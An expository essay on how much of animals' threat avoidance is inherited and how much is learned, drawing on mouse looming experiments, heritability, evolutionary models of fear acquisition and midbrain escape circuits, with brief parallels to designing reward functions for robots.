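# Innate and Learned Threat Avoidance in Animals, and How to Build Threat and Motivation Systems for Artificial Agents

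## What it means for threat avoidance to be innate or learned

Threat avoidance is what an animal does to stay alive around things that could kill or injure it. It includes noticing danger and responding by freezing, fleeing, hiding, threatening or fighting. Biologists call these actions defensive responses. Naturalists and psychologists have argued since Darwin's day over how much of this ability animals inherit and how much they learn. People who build artificial agents (programs and robots that choose their own actions) now face a similar question, because they have to decide what an agent should contain before it has experienced anything.

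Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put laboratory mice one at a time into a box with a monitor over most of the top and an opaque nest in one corner. After ten quiet minutes, a black disc appeared above the mouse and grew to ten times its width in a quarter of a second, much as a diving hawk would look from below. Researchers call this a looming stimulus. The first time they saw it, most of the mice ran for the nest and the others froze. Three of the ten set off before the disc had reached full size.

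The mouse could have inherited a direct connection from a certain pattern of light to the circuits for running. It can't have inherited a fear of hawks exactly, because it ran from a disc on a screen. Even with such a connection, the mouse had to run somewhere, and it had probably learned where the nest was during those ten quiet minutes. A response that takes a fraction of a second may therefore already mix inherited and learned parts.

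### What the words mean

*The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that the biologist Patrick Bateson found at least six meanings of "innate" in use: present at birth, due to a genetic difference, adapted by evolution, unchanging through development, shared by the whole species, and not learned. He and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later collected twenty-six candidate definitions. Bateson complained that researchers show a trait to be innate in one sense and then assume it is innate in another.

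The looming response is innate in some senses of the word but not in others. Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, tested mice of different ages. At 16 days, 11 of 12 never fled to the shelter. At 21 days mice fled on about 18% of trials, and at 28 days on about 66%. Mice kept in darkness for a week from day 21 fled on 22% of trials at day 28, compared with 54% for mice that spent the week in similar boxes with normal lighting. The response is therefore not present at birth, and ordinary visual experience affects it, but none of these mice had seen the looming disc before their first test. For questions about predators, the useful sense of "innate" is therefore narrow. An innate response develops reliably in a species without experience of the particular thing that triggers it, though it may appear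 late and change afterwards.

Early students of instinct relied on the deprivation experiment, in which they raised an animal with no chance to learn some behaviour and then checked whether the behaviour appeared anyway. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that a positive result shows only that the withheld experience was unnecessary, and does not rule out a role for the animal's other experience. Laboratory mice that have never met a hawk, for example, have presumably seen hands come down into their cages. Housing seems to matter too. Yilmaz and Meister moved their laboratory partway through the study and found that the Harvard mice fled every time and never froze, while some of the Caltech mice froze. Yilmaz and Meister suspected that living conditions in the two colonies caused the difference.

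A learned response, by contrast, is one that experience of the thing itself has produced or changed. Kranking's *How Do Animals Know What Their Predators Are?* reports that in 1998, about a year after wolves returned to Grand Teton National Park, the ecologist Joel Berger saw a wolf walk up to an elk and take it. Berger's colleague guessed that the elk had mistaken the wolf for a big coyote, which is no threat to an adult elk. After a while, the elk in the area began to behave quite differently.

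There are several kinds of learning. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a neutral cue predicts an event that already matters to it, regardless of its own actions. A rabbit that smells a fox, is bitten a moment later and escapes may panic at the smell from then on. In trial-and-error learning, an animal changes its behaviour according to the consequences of its past actions. Moose in Alaska that had lost calves to predators moved nearly five miles to give birth the next year, which looks like trial-and-error learning.

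Three further terms come from computer science. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. A mouse's policy might include running to its nest when a dark shape grows overhead and the nest is close. A reward function is the rule that scores events as good or bad for the learner. The learner doesn't choose this rule; a mouse can't decide whether a claw in its flank hurts. An innate drive is an inherited component of the reward function, such as pain being bad or food being good when hungry. Reinforcement learning is a family of algorithms that use these scores to learn which actions bring the most reward over time. For prey, this can mean giving up some reward now for safety later. A deer that grazes at the edge of the wood misses some good grass in the open meadow, but is more likely to survive when wolves come.

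### Four things an animal could inherit

With these terms the mouse's inheritance splits into parts, and "is fear of predators innate?" gets a different answer for each.

The simplest thing to inherit is a fixed link from a cue to a response. Development builds a detector for, say, a dark edge spreading overhead and connects it to the circuits for running or freezing. This part of the animal's policy is ready-made and needs no reward to work. Such an animal's threat avoidance is innate, though it inherits a response to the cue and only indirectly to the predator.

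That difference can be fatal. Kranking reports that eastern fence lizards have an innate defence of closing their eyes and lying still, which hides them from birds. But lying still is dangerous when invasive fire ants attack, since as few as 20 ants can kill a small lizard in a minute. Some lizards now twitch and scratch the ants off, but the ecologist Tracy Langkilde estimates that a whole population needs about 40 generations to make this change. Kranking's article describes the lizards as learning, but a change spread over 40 generations looks more like natural selection than individual learning.

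An animal could instead inherit a signal that marks some events as bad, with no information about which sights or smells come before them. *Conditioned Emotional Reactions* (Watson and Rayner, 1920) reports the best-known demonstration, on an infant called Albert B. At about nine months he showed no fear of a white rat, a rabbit or a dog, but he startled and cried when an experimenter struck a steel bar behind him. Two months later, the experimenters began to strike the bar whenever he touched the rat. After seven pairings, the sight of the rat alone made him cry and crawl away, and five days later he also shrank from the rabbit, the dog and a fur coat. One child is thin evidence, and Beck (2009) notes the study's lack of methodological rigour, but the logic of the design is sound. Albert learned to fear the rat because it was paired with a noise that already frightened him. If animals come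 to fear predators in this way, that fear is learned, but their aversion to pain or noise is innate.

Animals could also inherit a tendency to learn some fears more easily than others, which psychologists call prepared learning. For example, a monkey might have no fear of snakes until something bad happens near one, but then need only one bad experience to fear them, where it would need twenty to fear a flower. Whether such a fear is innate has no yes-or-no answer, because the fear requires experience but the ease of acquiring it is inherited. Calling a fear easy to learn also requires a comparison, here with the fear of flowers. Berger's elk might be an example of prepared learning. He found that prey animals in places without large carnivores reacted less to the sounds of predators, so their wariness evidently depends on experience. Kranking points out that the species Berger studied had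 evolved alongside the predators they later learned to recognise. That history may have left elk with a bias toward learning to fear those predators, or elk may just be good learners. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing how fast elk learn to fear an equally dangerous animal with which they share no evolutionary history.

The last candidate is a general learning algorithm, a procedure for finding patterns that contains nothing about danger. It learns from scratch if its adjustable parts start out random or empty, so that its first outputs are useless to the animal. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace leaned towards general abilities of some sort. He thought that birds could build their nests by imitation and a little reasoning, without any instinct for nests. An animal with only a general learner has no innate fear of predators. Even if it learned to predict exactly where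 a hawk will strike, it would have no reason to move, because no part of it scores the strike as bad. The learning algorithm needs a reward function, or something that does the same job, before it can produce avoidance.

A mouse could have all of these at once and rely on them to different degrees for different dangers. It might have a fixed link for shapes that loom overhead, but rely on pain and conditioning to avoid a trap.

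### The main positions

Nativists explain behaviour mainly by specific inherited structure. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who founded ethology (the study of animal behaviour as a product of evolution), at first described innate behaviour as constant in form, typical of the species, and fully formed even in animals raised alone without practice. Evolutionary psychologists later revived this approach to study the human mind. They look for specialised mechanisms that natural selection shaped to solve particular problems, such as avoiding predators.

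In 1965, after Lehrman's attack, Lorenz redefined a trait as innate to the extent that inherited information, rather than information gathered during life, explains its fit to the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a water flea, *Daphnia pulex*, which grows defensive armour if it detects chemical traces of predators while it develops. That armour reflects information from the flea's own surroundings. An earlier version of the entry adds that an armoured mother's offspring grow armour even if they detect no predators themselves. On Lorenz's account their armour would count as innate, which is a bit odd, since the mother got the information only one generation ago. It is still useful to ask where the information came from, and we can ask it separately for each of the four kinds of inheritance.

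Learning theorists from John B. Watson onward wanted the inherited part to be very small. Watson held that infants are born with three emotional reactions (fear, rage and love), that only loud noises and sudden loss of support trigger fear at first, and that conditioning accounts for the rest. The psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo thought that calling any behaviour instinctive postponed the real question of how the animal came to have it.

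Another group holds that inherited signals train learned behaviour. William James came close to this view in 1890, when he wrote that most instincts exist to give rise to habits and then fade. Modern versions use rewards and teaching signals in place of instincts. In one, a mostly inherited "steering subsystem" deep in the brain sends these signals to a cortex that learns from scratch.

These camps are closer than their history suggests, since few people now deny that animals both inherit and learn threat avoidance. They still disagree about how detailed the inherited part can be, and in particular whether a genome could attach fear directly to a concept like "predator" when each animal has to form that concept for itself.

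### Why "heritable" does not mean "innate"

It would be convenient if one could settle all this with a number, and there is a number that seems made for the purpose. Heritability is the share of the differences between individuals in a population that goes with genetic differences between them. In its simplest form:

heritability = genetic variance / (genetic variance + environmental variance)

Heritability runs from 0 to 1. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls it "a vulgar fallacy" to read a heritability of 0.6 as "60% innate", as people often do.

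*How Heritability Misleads about Race* (Block, 1996) explains the mistake with fingers and earrings. In any normal environment, genes cause people to have five fingers on each hand. Yet the heritability of finger number is almost certainly very low, because accidents and problems in the womb cause most of the differences in number. By contrast, genes don't determine whether people wear earrings, but wearing them was highly heritable when only women did so, because it correlated with a chromosomal difference.

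The mice in the looming experiments are another example. They belonged to an inbred strain, so they were close to genetically identical. With almost no genetic variance, the heritability of their escape response must be near zero, even though researchers treat that response as a model of innate behaviour.

Heritability also moves when nothing about inheritance has changed. Suppose that in some population of wild mice the variance in escape speed is 60 units from genes and 40 from environment, so the heritability is 0.6. Raise the next generation in identical cages, and let the environmental variance fall to 10. Heritability rises to 60/70, or about 0.86, with the same genes and the same inherited circuits as before. (This assumes that genetic and environmental effects simply add up. Often they don't, which is one more reason not to carry a figure from one population to another.)

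A high heritability figure doesn't rule out learning either. Imagine that genes make some deer paler than others, that wolves chase the pale ones more, and that deer grow wary by being chased. Wariness would then be heritable in that herd, even though every deer had learned all of its wariness. A heritability figure helps explain why one deer is warier than another, but it can't be used to predict how deer in general would respond to wolves if they had never met one.

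### The same choice in artificial agents

Natural selection determined what the mouse starts life with. An engineer has to choose this for an artificial agent, and the options are much the same. Suppose a robot should stay off staircases. The engineer can write a rule that stops the wheels when a sensor no longer detects the floor, which is a fixed link. Or she can put a penalty for falling into the reward function and let reinforcement learning find a policy that avoids falling. She can also design the robot's neural network to make some things easier to learn. A convolutional network, for instance, treats neighbouring pixels as related even before training. She also has to choose the learning algorithm.

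The rule works from the first day, but it covers only the drop the designer had in mind. It may fail the robot at the edge of a pond, just as lying still fails the lizard among ants. The penalty covers every kind of fall, including ones the designer never thought of, but a robot that learns from the penalty alone has to fall before it can learn to avoid falling.

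## Why lethal dangers are hard to learn about by trial and error

A robot that falls down the stairs can go back to the workshop and try again. A mouse that a hawk has caught gets no second try, and this is the main reason to expect animals to inherit at least part of their defence against predators. The argument is short:

1. An animal learns by trial and error to avoid something only if it suffers a bad consequence and survives.
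2. A predator that succeeds leaves no survivor.
3. So prey can't learn to avoid a predator from their own deaths.

Fanselow (2018) argues in *The role of learning in threat imminence and defensive behaviors* that trial and error is "an evolutionarily unviable option" against predators, because one ineffective response will probably end an animal's chances of reproducing. In other situations, trial and error usually serves animals well because it lets them gradually improve the balance of gains and losses.

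The survivors' experience is also misleading. Suppose an antelope has a 1% chance of being killed by a crocodile each time it visits a waterhole. After fifty visits, about 61% of the antelope are still alive, and all of them have drunk safely fifty times. If they learn only from their own experience, they will trust the waterhole more than they did at the start.

Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016), in *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, built this problem into a computer simulation. Their simulated animals chose again and again among ten options, such as patches of food, each with a reward between 0 and 20. Up to seven of the options were dangerous, and a dangerous option killed the animal half of the time. After each choice, the survivors updated the value they expected from the option:

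new value = old value + 0.3 × (reward received − old value)

Every animal began by expecting 10 from each option. If one of them picks a dangerous option that pays 18 and survives, its expectation rises to 12.4, and after a second lucky escape to about 14.1. If it dies, it updates nothing. Animals that learned alone could therefore never get a negative value for a dangerous option from experience. As Lindström and colleagues note, they could only inherit one. (The inherited value, which the paper calls preparedness, was added to the learned value whenever the animal chose. It is a ready-made preference, and so differs from prepared learning, which is a readiness to learn.)

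Lindström and colleagues wrote these rules themselves, so the simulation illustrates the logic of the argument but can't confirm that real animals work this way. In the simulation, populations with inherited preferences had far fewer deaths from dangerous options but collected less reward overall, partly because they stuck to a few options after others had become better.

### What the early encounters cost

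An animal that has to learn about a predator runs its greatest risks at the beginning. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and describe no real species. Imagine prey with an innate fear of their predator, which face a 0.05 chance of death at every encounter. Other prey have to learn. They face a 0.20 chance of death in each of their first three encounters, but only 0.02 afterwards, because a fear that an animal has learned from this particular predator fits it better than a ready-made one. The chances of surviving *n* encounters (for *n* of three or more) are then:

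innate fear: 0.95ⁿ

learned fear: 0.80³ × 0.98ⁿ⁻³

The table also includes learners whose early risk is 0.50.

| Encounters | Innate fear | Learned fear, early risk 0.20 | Learned fear, early risk 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.774 | 0.492 | 0.120 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.444 | 0.109 |
| 20 | 0.358 | 0.363 | 0.089 |
| 65 | 0.036 | 0.146 | 0.036 |

After five encounters, about 77% of the innately fearful prey are alive, against 49% of the learners. The learners move ahead only at about the twentieth encounter. If their early risk is 0.50, they need about 65 encounters to catch up, and by then fewer than 4% of either group are still alive.

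The crossing point follows from a formula. Write *k* for the number of encounters the learner needs, *e* for its early risk, *s* for its later risk and *i* for the constant risk with innate fear. Then the two are level at

n = k × ln[(1 − s)/(1 − e)] / ln[(1 − s)/(1 − i)]

With *k* = 3 and *e* = 0.20, this comes to 19.6. The number of encounters needed to learn matters as much as any other term in the formula. If a learner needs one encounter instead of three, it moves ahead at the seventh encounter.

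Comparing survival also makes learners look better than they are, because an animal that dies early loses all its later chances to breed. If both kinds breed once after each encounter they survive, the learners' total number of broods doesn't catch up until the 52nd encounter. An animal that will meet this predator only ten times in its life would therefore produce fewer broods as a learner.

Some real prey do seem more likely to be killed when they are inexperienced. *Naïve prey exhibit reduced antipredator behavior and survivorship* (Martin, 2014) compared farm-reared crayfish with wild-caught ones of the same species. Chemical traces of largemouth bass, a predator the species evolved alongside, did not change how the farmed crayfish moved or used shelter, while the wild ones responded strongly. When Martin tethered crayfish in the field, the farmed ones suffered three times as much predation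 as the wild ones. This is roughly what one would expect if crayfish have to learn about bass. But the wild-caught crayfish had also survived in the wild until they were captured, so some of the gap may come from which crayfish survive rather than from what they learn.

### When learned fear evolves anyway

Bishop, Servedio and Lerch (2024), in *The evolution of fear-acquisition strategies under predation*, modelled the same trade-off over many generations. They assume that animals that learn their fear face a higher risk from predators at first, and a lower one later as they survive attacks. Bishop, Lerch and Servedio, in *Mathematically Modeling the Evolution of Fear Acquisition Strategies in Predator-Prey Encounters*, describe an earlier version of the model, in which two variants of one gene compete over generations in an infinitely large population of prey. Each variant sets α, the proportion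 of an animal's fear that is innate, from 0 (all learned) to 1 (all innate). Prey meet predators at a rate λ in each generation. The danger of an encounter is the probability that it kills the animal, and an animal's learned fear depends on the total danger of its past encounters.

Three conditions favoured learned fear in the 2024 model: frequent encounters with predators, predators that are not very dangerous, and effective learning. All three fit the crossing formula. Frequent encounters give the learner time to get past the crossing point, a less dangerous predator lowers *e*, and better learning lowers *k* or *s*.

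The first two conditions have opposite effects in the model, but they are easy to confuse, since people would call a place dangerous either because it has many predators or because its predators rarely miss. *Long-term anti-predator learning and memory differ across populations and sexes* reports a study of an intertidal snail that starts from the expectation that innate recognition should dominate where predator pressure is consistently high or predators are of few kinds, and learning where predators are varied and changeable. This seems to contradict the model, but it may not, because "predator pressure" combines how often prey meet predators with how often a meeting kills, and only the killing favours innate fear in the model. The earlier version of the model had just one type of predator, so it couldn't test the effect of variety.

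Predators can also make other kinds of learning less worthwhile. In one simulation from *Modelling the evolution of cognitive styles*, fast learning evolved when it let animals exploit a food that was hard to handle. When predation shortened their lives, the animals no longer had time to learn to handle that food, and fast learning did not evolve. Under other settings, predation had the opposite effect.

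Animals often combine innate and learned fear, but in the 2024 model this happened only if fear or learning carried a fitness penalty, and especially if learning did. Without such penalties, the population evolved only one or the other, likely because selection kept pushing in the same direction. If every extra bit of innate fear improves an animal's prospects, however much it already has, selection will carry the population all the way to innate fear, and in the opposite conditions all the way to learned fear. A population settles in between only if some learning helps but more doesn't. A penalty can create these conditions. For example, if learning takes time or energy, an animal may do best to learn the most useful part of its fear and inherit the rest.

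Fear can itself reduce an animal's reproduction when the frightened animal eats less or misses chances to mate. In the earlier version, Bishop and colleagues were surprised to find that this reproductive penalty affected innate and learned fear about equally, whereas a penalty on learning favoured innate fear. If the model is right, the mixtures of innate and learned fear found in nature suggest that such penalties are common. The mixtures could also have a cause that the earlier version left out, such as learning from other animals.

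### Learning from attacks that fail

The argument from lethality rules out only learning from fatal attacks. To conclude that fear of predators must be innate, one also has to assume that prey have no other way to learn about them. There are at least five other possible sources of learning: failed attacks, pain, experience of other dangers, watching other animals, and reasoning from a model of the world.

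Failed attacks are common. *How do fish miss?* gives success rates from under 50% to 85% for some predatory mammals, around 25% or less for some fish-eating birds, and from 23% to 100% for fishes. Many predators therefore leave plenty of survivors from their failed attacks, even though a successful attack leaves none (premise 2).

Prey that survive one strike may still be killed by a later one. *Early Bird Special* reports on tiger sharks hunting young albatrosses at Kure Atoll in the Pacific. Only 32.8% of strikes succeeded, but the sharks killed 20 of the 26 birds they attacked. Five of those birds died on the first strike. The other fifteen survived at least one strike but had very little time to learn from it before they were killed.

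Injuries leave even fewer survivors able to benefit from the experience. *Deathly Drool*, a paper about Komodo dragons, reports 17 attacks on deer and pigs, 12 of which were fatal. Of the five animals that got away, a second dragon soon killed one, two died within hours, one fled with four other dragons in pursuit, and one limped off alone. So although about 30% of the attacks failed, only one or two of the 17 animals had any prospect of using what they had learned.

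Vermeij (2017), in *Evolution in the Consumer Age*, argues instead that defences can evolve by natural selection only because some attacks fail. If every attack succeeded, a slightly quicker or warier animal would die like the rest, and its offspring would inherit no advantage. High failure rates therefore help inherited defences evolve and also give individuals a chance to learn, so we can't infer from them whether a species relies on inherited defences or on learning.

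To learn from a near miss, an animal must also register it as bad. A bird is physically no worse off after a shark misses it. If the bird's reward function penalized only actual damage, it would learn nothing from the attack, or even learn that sharks are harmless. It has to inherit an aversion to something that happens in both failed and successful attacks, such as a sudden rush, a grip on the body, or pain.

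### Pain as a stand-in for death

Pain is the most obvious of these. Many things that can kill an animal, such as a predator's teeth, hurt it first, so an animal that avoids pain will avoid many causes of death without any experience or idea of dying. The learner must still survive the bad consequence (premise 1), but it can survive pain. *Update on neurobiological mechanisms of fear* notes that a single pairing of a neutral cue with something like pain can create a learned fear, even if the two don't occur at the same moment.

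Fanselow bases his own answer to the lethality problem on this. In his view, prey inherit a small set of defensive responses, such as freezing, and a fast form of Pavlovian conditioning through which they learn when to use them. Since an animal doesn't have to discover these defenses by trial and error, it only has to learn which dangers call for them, and one bad experience may be enough.

He supports this with a finding about electric shock. Rats freeze after their first shock, and for years researchers thought this was an innate reaction to shock. But if the shock comes the moment the rat enters the box, the rat doesn't freeze afterwards. It freezes only if it has spent some time in the box before the shock, which suggests that it has learned, in one trial, to fear the box. Rats that enter a chamber at the same moment as a cat don't freeze either. Fanselow uses the phrase "the myth of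 the first time" for the assumption that an animal's first reaction to something new must be innate.

Fanselow also points to Kim's experiments, in which a motorised Lego robot surged at rats while they were looking for food. The rats defended themselves on the first exposure, although their ancestors had never encountered such a robot, and Fanselow concludes that they must have learned about it immediately. That doesn't seem to follow, because the rats could have inherited a response to anything large that rushes at them, just as the mice fled from a looming disc despite having no evolutionary history with monitors. Even if the rats did learn to fear the robot's appearance, they must already have found something about the surge aversive in order to learn from it.

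The sources disagree about whether pain triggers fear directly. *Update on neurobiological mechanisms of fear* lists pain, along with predators and heights, as an innate trigger of fear, whereas Fanselow holds that shock conditions fear without directly provoking it. On both accounts, animals inherit pain's ability to produce fear, whether directly or through conditioning, and on Fanselow's they also inherit the defensive responses.

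Pain can teach a wild animal to avoid a predator only if the animal survives the attack. The psychologist Robert Bolles doubted that predators give prey a convenient warning followed by a bite they can survive. Conservationists can arrange such lessons in captivity by pairing the signs of a predator with an unpleasant experience before releasing the animals. *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* reports that fish, birds and mammals have all improved their antipredator skills this way, but argues that such training is probably not the answer for prey that fail to recognise predators. *Survival benefits of antipredator training in captive-reared salmon* is more encouraging. It reports that salmon conditioned with predator cues could survive significantly better after release, although the benefit depended on the context.

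### Learning from other dangers and other animals

An animal may avoid a predator it has never met if it has experience of something similar. Similarly, a person poisoned by one food may avoid another that resembles it. Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026), in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, think fear of new things works largely this way. They argue that no stimulus is completely new to an animal, because its brain immediately compares each one with past experience. In their model, fear of novelty combines generalisation from learned fears, innate fears, and extinction, in which an animal learns to suppress a fear that has proved unnecessary.

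An animal can learn to fear a predator it has never met by generalising from a similar threat. Generalisation can't supply its first fear, though, because the animal needs a bad experience or an innate fear to generalise from. It also needs some measure of similarity. A fox resembles a wolf in shape and a fallen leaf in colour, so an animal that generalised by colour from a frightening fox would also hide from fallen leaves.

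How widely an animal should generalise is harder still to learn from experience. In *Ecological uncertainty and antipredator behaviour*, Brown and Godin (2023) point out that ignoring a real threat may mean death, while fleeing from a harmless one wastes time, energy and chances to feed or mate. They expect prey that are uncertain about local risks to overestimate threats. But an animal can learn from what it loses to false alarms and not from a fatal miss, so if it adjusted its caution by trial and error alone, it would tend to become less cautious than it should be. Something else, most plausibly an inherited bias towards caution, has to correct for this. Dorfman and colleagues describe such a bias when they note that a young animal is safer fearing all long, slithering creatures than one venomous species. Extinction can then narrow the fear.

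An animal can learn about a lethal danger and survive if it watches another animal die. In Lindström and colleagues' simulation, an observer that saw another animal die treated the event as a reward of −1,000, fifty times the size of the best reward available. Under the updating rule above, seeing one death lowers an option's expected value from 10 to −293. Lindström and colleagues programmed the −1,000 into the observer, which did not have to learn it from experience. A real observer would have to inherit something comparable, perhaps distress at another's alarm or injury, to learn anything from seeing a death.

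Inheriting what parents have learned doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Some of the simulated animals passed their learned values on to their offspring but did not watch others. They could pass on which options were rewarding but not which were lethal, because any animal that discovered a lethal option died from it.

### Reasoning about a danger in advance

Finally, an animal might work out that something is deadly before it harms anyone. This isn't trial and error, so the argument's first premise doesn't apply. Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues (2015), in *The ecology of human fear*, propose that humans and other animals have a "Survival Optimization System" for defence against recurring and novel threats, with prediction central to it. An animal with a good enough model of its surroundings might combine what it knows about teeth, speed and its own soft belly, and avoid a predator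 it had never met.

The animal would still need a reward function that scores the predicted outcome as bad. An aversion to pain is enough if the model predicts a painful bite, so the animal doesn't need an inherited fear of death. Reasoning therefore relies on less specific inherited traits than the other routes do. The animal must inherit a drive such as pain avoidance and whatever it needs to build and consult the model. Reasoning also requires the most knowledge, which a newborn animal doesn't have.

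Trial and error also takes time. Fanselow thinks prey can behave flexibly while a predator is only a possibility, for example by changing when and how they eat, but that preprogrammed responses take over once the predator appears. A deer can take all morning to choose a safe place to graze, whereas mice under Yilmaz and Meister's looming disc had about a quarter of a second to react.

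## Threat responses that appear without experience of the threat

A mouse with a quarter of a second to react needs a response that is ready in advance. A deprivation experiment can show whether an animal has such a response before it meets the danger. But, as Lehrman objected, the animal may still have needed some other experience to develop the response.

Wall-hugging in rats seems to depend on early experience with walls. It looks innate because rats do it both in the wild and in laboratories, and nearly every rat grows up near something solid and acquires the habit. *Survival Decision Making* (Zambetti, 2022) describes a 1934 experiment in which rats raised without any opaque walls did not hug walls as adults. Zambetti suggests that rats inherit an avoidance of open space and that wall-hugging develops from it as a habit.

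If a deprived animal fails to respond, the result is harder to interpret, because the animal may have missed an experience that normally builds the response, or the deprivation may have harmed something more basic, such as its eyesight. The experimenter also has to decide what to withhold, which was the problem with the most famous experiment of this kind.

### The hawk and the goose

In the 1930s Lorenz and Tinbergen moved cardboard silhouettes over young birds. One silhouette had a short projection on one side of its wings and a long one on the other. It looked like a hawk, with a short neck and a long tail, when the short end was in front, and like a goose when the long end was in front. The encyclopedia article *Hawk/goose effect* reports that this silhouette frightened birds only when it moved in the hawk's direction. Since the cardboard was the same both times, Tinbergen concluded that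 the birds recognised the hawk's shape innately. Lorenz put more weight on speed, because a hawk seems to move slowly for its size.

Hirsch and colleagues could not repeat the result with Leghorn chickens in 1955. In 1961 Wolfgang Schleidt tested free-ranging geese, ducks and turkeys, and found that they feared the models whatever their shape, and feared them less as the trials went on. He then tested five turkeys that had grown up in a room without windows. Their behaviour also fitted what he called selective habituation, in which a young bird starts out afraid of anything that passes overhead and stops reacting to the shapes it sees often. Where geese fly over many times a day and hawks rarely do, a bird will get used to geese and stay afraid of hawks.

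If Schleidt is right, experimenters must withhold both hawks and geese to make a bird naive about hawks, because the difference between its reactions to the two comes from experience of the harmless bird. On this account, birds still inherit a wariness of things moving overhead, and Schleidt's results supported Lorenz's point about speed. But five turkeys are too few to show that this is true of all birds. In some experiments, birds feared a hawk silhouette more than a circle, a triangle or a general bird shape, and the strength of the effect varied with species and experience.

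### What the mouse's eye detects

The looming disc gives researchers more control, because they can compare it with displays that differ from it in one respect. Yilmaz and Meister showed a second group of ten mice a white disc that expanded, a white disc that shrank, a disc that darkened without growing, and, always last, the black expanding disc. Only the black expanding disc made mice flee within a second, even though by then they had had the most time to get used to displays overhead. The mice did not flee when the black disc expanded under the floor instead.

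Speed also mattered. Mice fled within a second when the disc grew at 35 degrees of visual angle per second. At ten times that speed, some fled, but later, and at a tenth of it, the disc had no such effect. A pattern moving behind the disc also reduced fast escapes. The trigger is therefore roughly a dark edge spreading outwards overhead, at a certain speed, against a still background, and it includes almost none of the features a person would use to recognise a hawk.

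Part of this selection happens in the retina. *Dendritic and parallel processing of visual threats in the retina* identifies a cell type there, the VG3 amacrine cell, that responds strongly to looming but not to related kinds of motion. VG3 cells excite two types of ganglion cell, the cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain. Yilmaz and Meister had already proposed a role for one of these types, the W3 cell, based on the mouse's behaviour. W3 cells are concentrated in the part of the retina that receives light from above, and background motion suppresses them, much as it suppresses the mouse's escape. *Off Starburst Amacrine Cells in the Retina Trigger Looming-Evoked Fear Responses* attributes a role to another cell type, so the selection probably doesn't depend on VG3 cells alone.

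### From the eye to the escape

The ganglion cells send signals to the superior colliculus, a layered structure on top of the midbrain that holds a map of what the eyes see. The middle part of the colliculus covers the upper visual field, and its sides cover the lower. According to *A specialized reciprocal connectivity suggests a link between the mechanisms*, stimulating the middle makes rodents freeze or escape, whereas stimulating the sides makes them explore. This is a sensible default for a mouse, since hawks come from above and seeds lie on the ground.

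Deeper layers of the colliculus connect to the periaqueductal grey, a region further inside the midbrain. Evans, Stempel and colleagues studied this connection in mice in *A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions* (2018). They recorded neurons in both regions while the mice moved freely, and used light to control the neurons. Excitatory neurons in the colliculus were more active when the threat was more intense. Those in the upper (dorsal) part of the periaqueductal grey reflected only the choice to escape, and also controlled how vigorously the mouse ran.

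The connection from the superior colliculus to the periaqueductal grey is weak and unreliable, but the mice could not escape properly without it. A brief burst from a few collicular neurons usually fails to activate the periaqueductal grey. During a strong threat, however, collicular neurons keep firing because they excite one another, and repeated use briefly strengthens the connection. Enough excitation then reaches the periaqueductal grey to trigger an escape. Evans and colleagues propose that the weakness of the connection creates the circuit's threshold for escape.

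A toy version with made-up numbers shows how such a threshold behaves. Suppose that at each moment the mouse keeps 80% of its current threat level and adds whatever new evidence its eyes supply:

new threat level = 0.8 × old threat level + new evidence

The mouse runs when the level reaches 10. With evidence of 6 per step, the level goes from 6 to 10.8, so the mouse runs at the second step. With evidence of 3 per step, the level climbs through 3, 5.4, 7.3 and 8.9 and passes 10 at the fifth step. With evidence of 1 per step, the level never rises above 5, so the mouse never runs, however long the stimulus lasts. Real mice behave similarly. Evans and colleagues found that more intense threats made escape more likely and more vigorous.

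Detecting a threat and fleeing from it are separate steps, and an animal may see a predator long before running away. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* credits the biologists Ydenberg and Dill with stressing this distinction, whereas earlier work treated the moment of flight as the moment of detection. The fastest escapes include those triggered by the Mauthner cells of fish, which receive signals directly from the nerve that serves the inner ear and can start an escape within milliseconds.

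The location of the escape threshold is less clear than it seemed in 2018. *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape* (Stempel, Evans and colleagues, 2024) examines inhibitory neurons that fire constantly and hold back the neurons that start an escape. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, where the group works, has since described the escape neurons as having a hair trigger. If those neurons need very little input to fire, more of the filtering has to happen earlier, in the colliculus.

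The midbrain pathway may also be only part of the explanation. Zambetti tested foraging rats and found that a three-dimensional model owl frightened them far more than a flat looming image. Damage to the superior colliculus abolished their fear of the owl, but so did inactivating part of the amygdala, a forebrain region involved in learned fear. A rat apparently needs the amygdala when deciding whether to keep feeding under an owl, although a mouse's first dash may be possible without it.

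### When to freeze and when to run

Fanselow's theory of the predatory imminence continuum ranks threats by how close the prey is to being killed. Before any encounter, when a predator is only a possibility, the prey changes when and where it feeds. In the post-encounter stage, when it has detected a predator that has not attacked, it mostly freezes. In the circa-strike stage, when the attack is under way or about to begin, it runs, jumps or bites. Imminence depends on more than distance, so a hawk diving from thirty metres away is a more imminent threat than one perched ten metres away.

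Researchers imitate the later two stages with a small dark shape that sweeps across the ceiling and a looming disc. *Different coding characteristics between flight and freezing in dorsal periaqueductal gray* compared 30 trials of each, counted the mice's behaviors in each tenth of a second, and fitted curves to the counts. The freezing curve peaked at about 26 for the sweeping shape and 4.5 for the disc. The flight curve peaked at about 3.4 for the sweeping shape and 18 for the disc.

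Freezing makes sense against a distant hawk because, as Yilmaz and Meister point out, birds of prey find mice by sight and sound, and a motionless mouse is harder to see or hear. Freezing is less useful against a fox close enough to smell the mouse. In humans, imminent threats increase activity in the midbrain, including the periaqueductal grey, whereas threats at the post-encounter stage activate the forebrain more. This fits Fanselow's distinction between flexible and preprogrammed behaviour.

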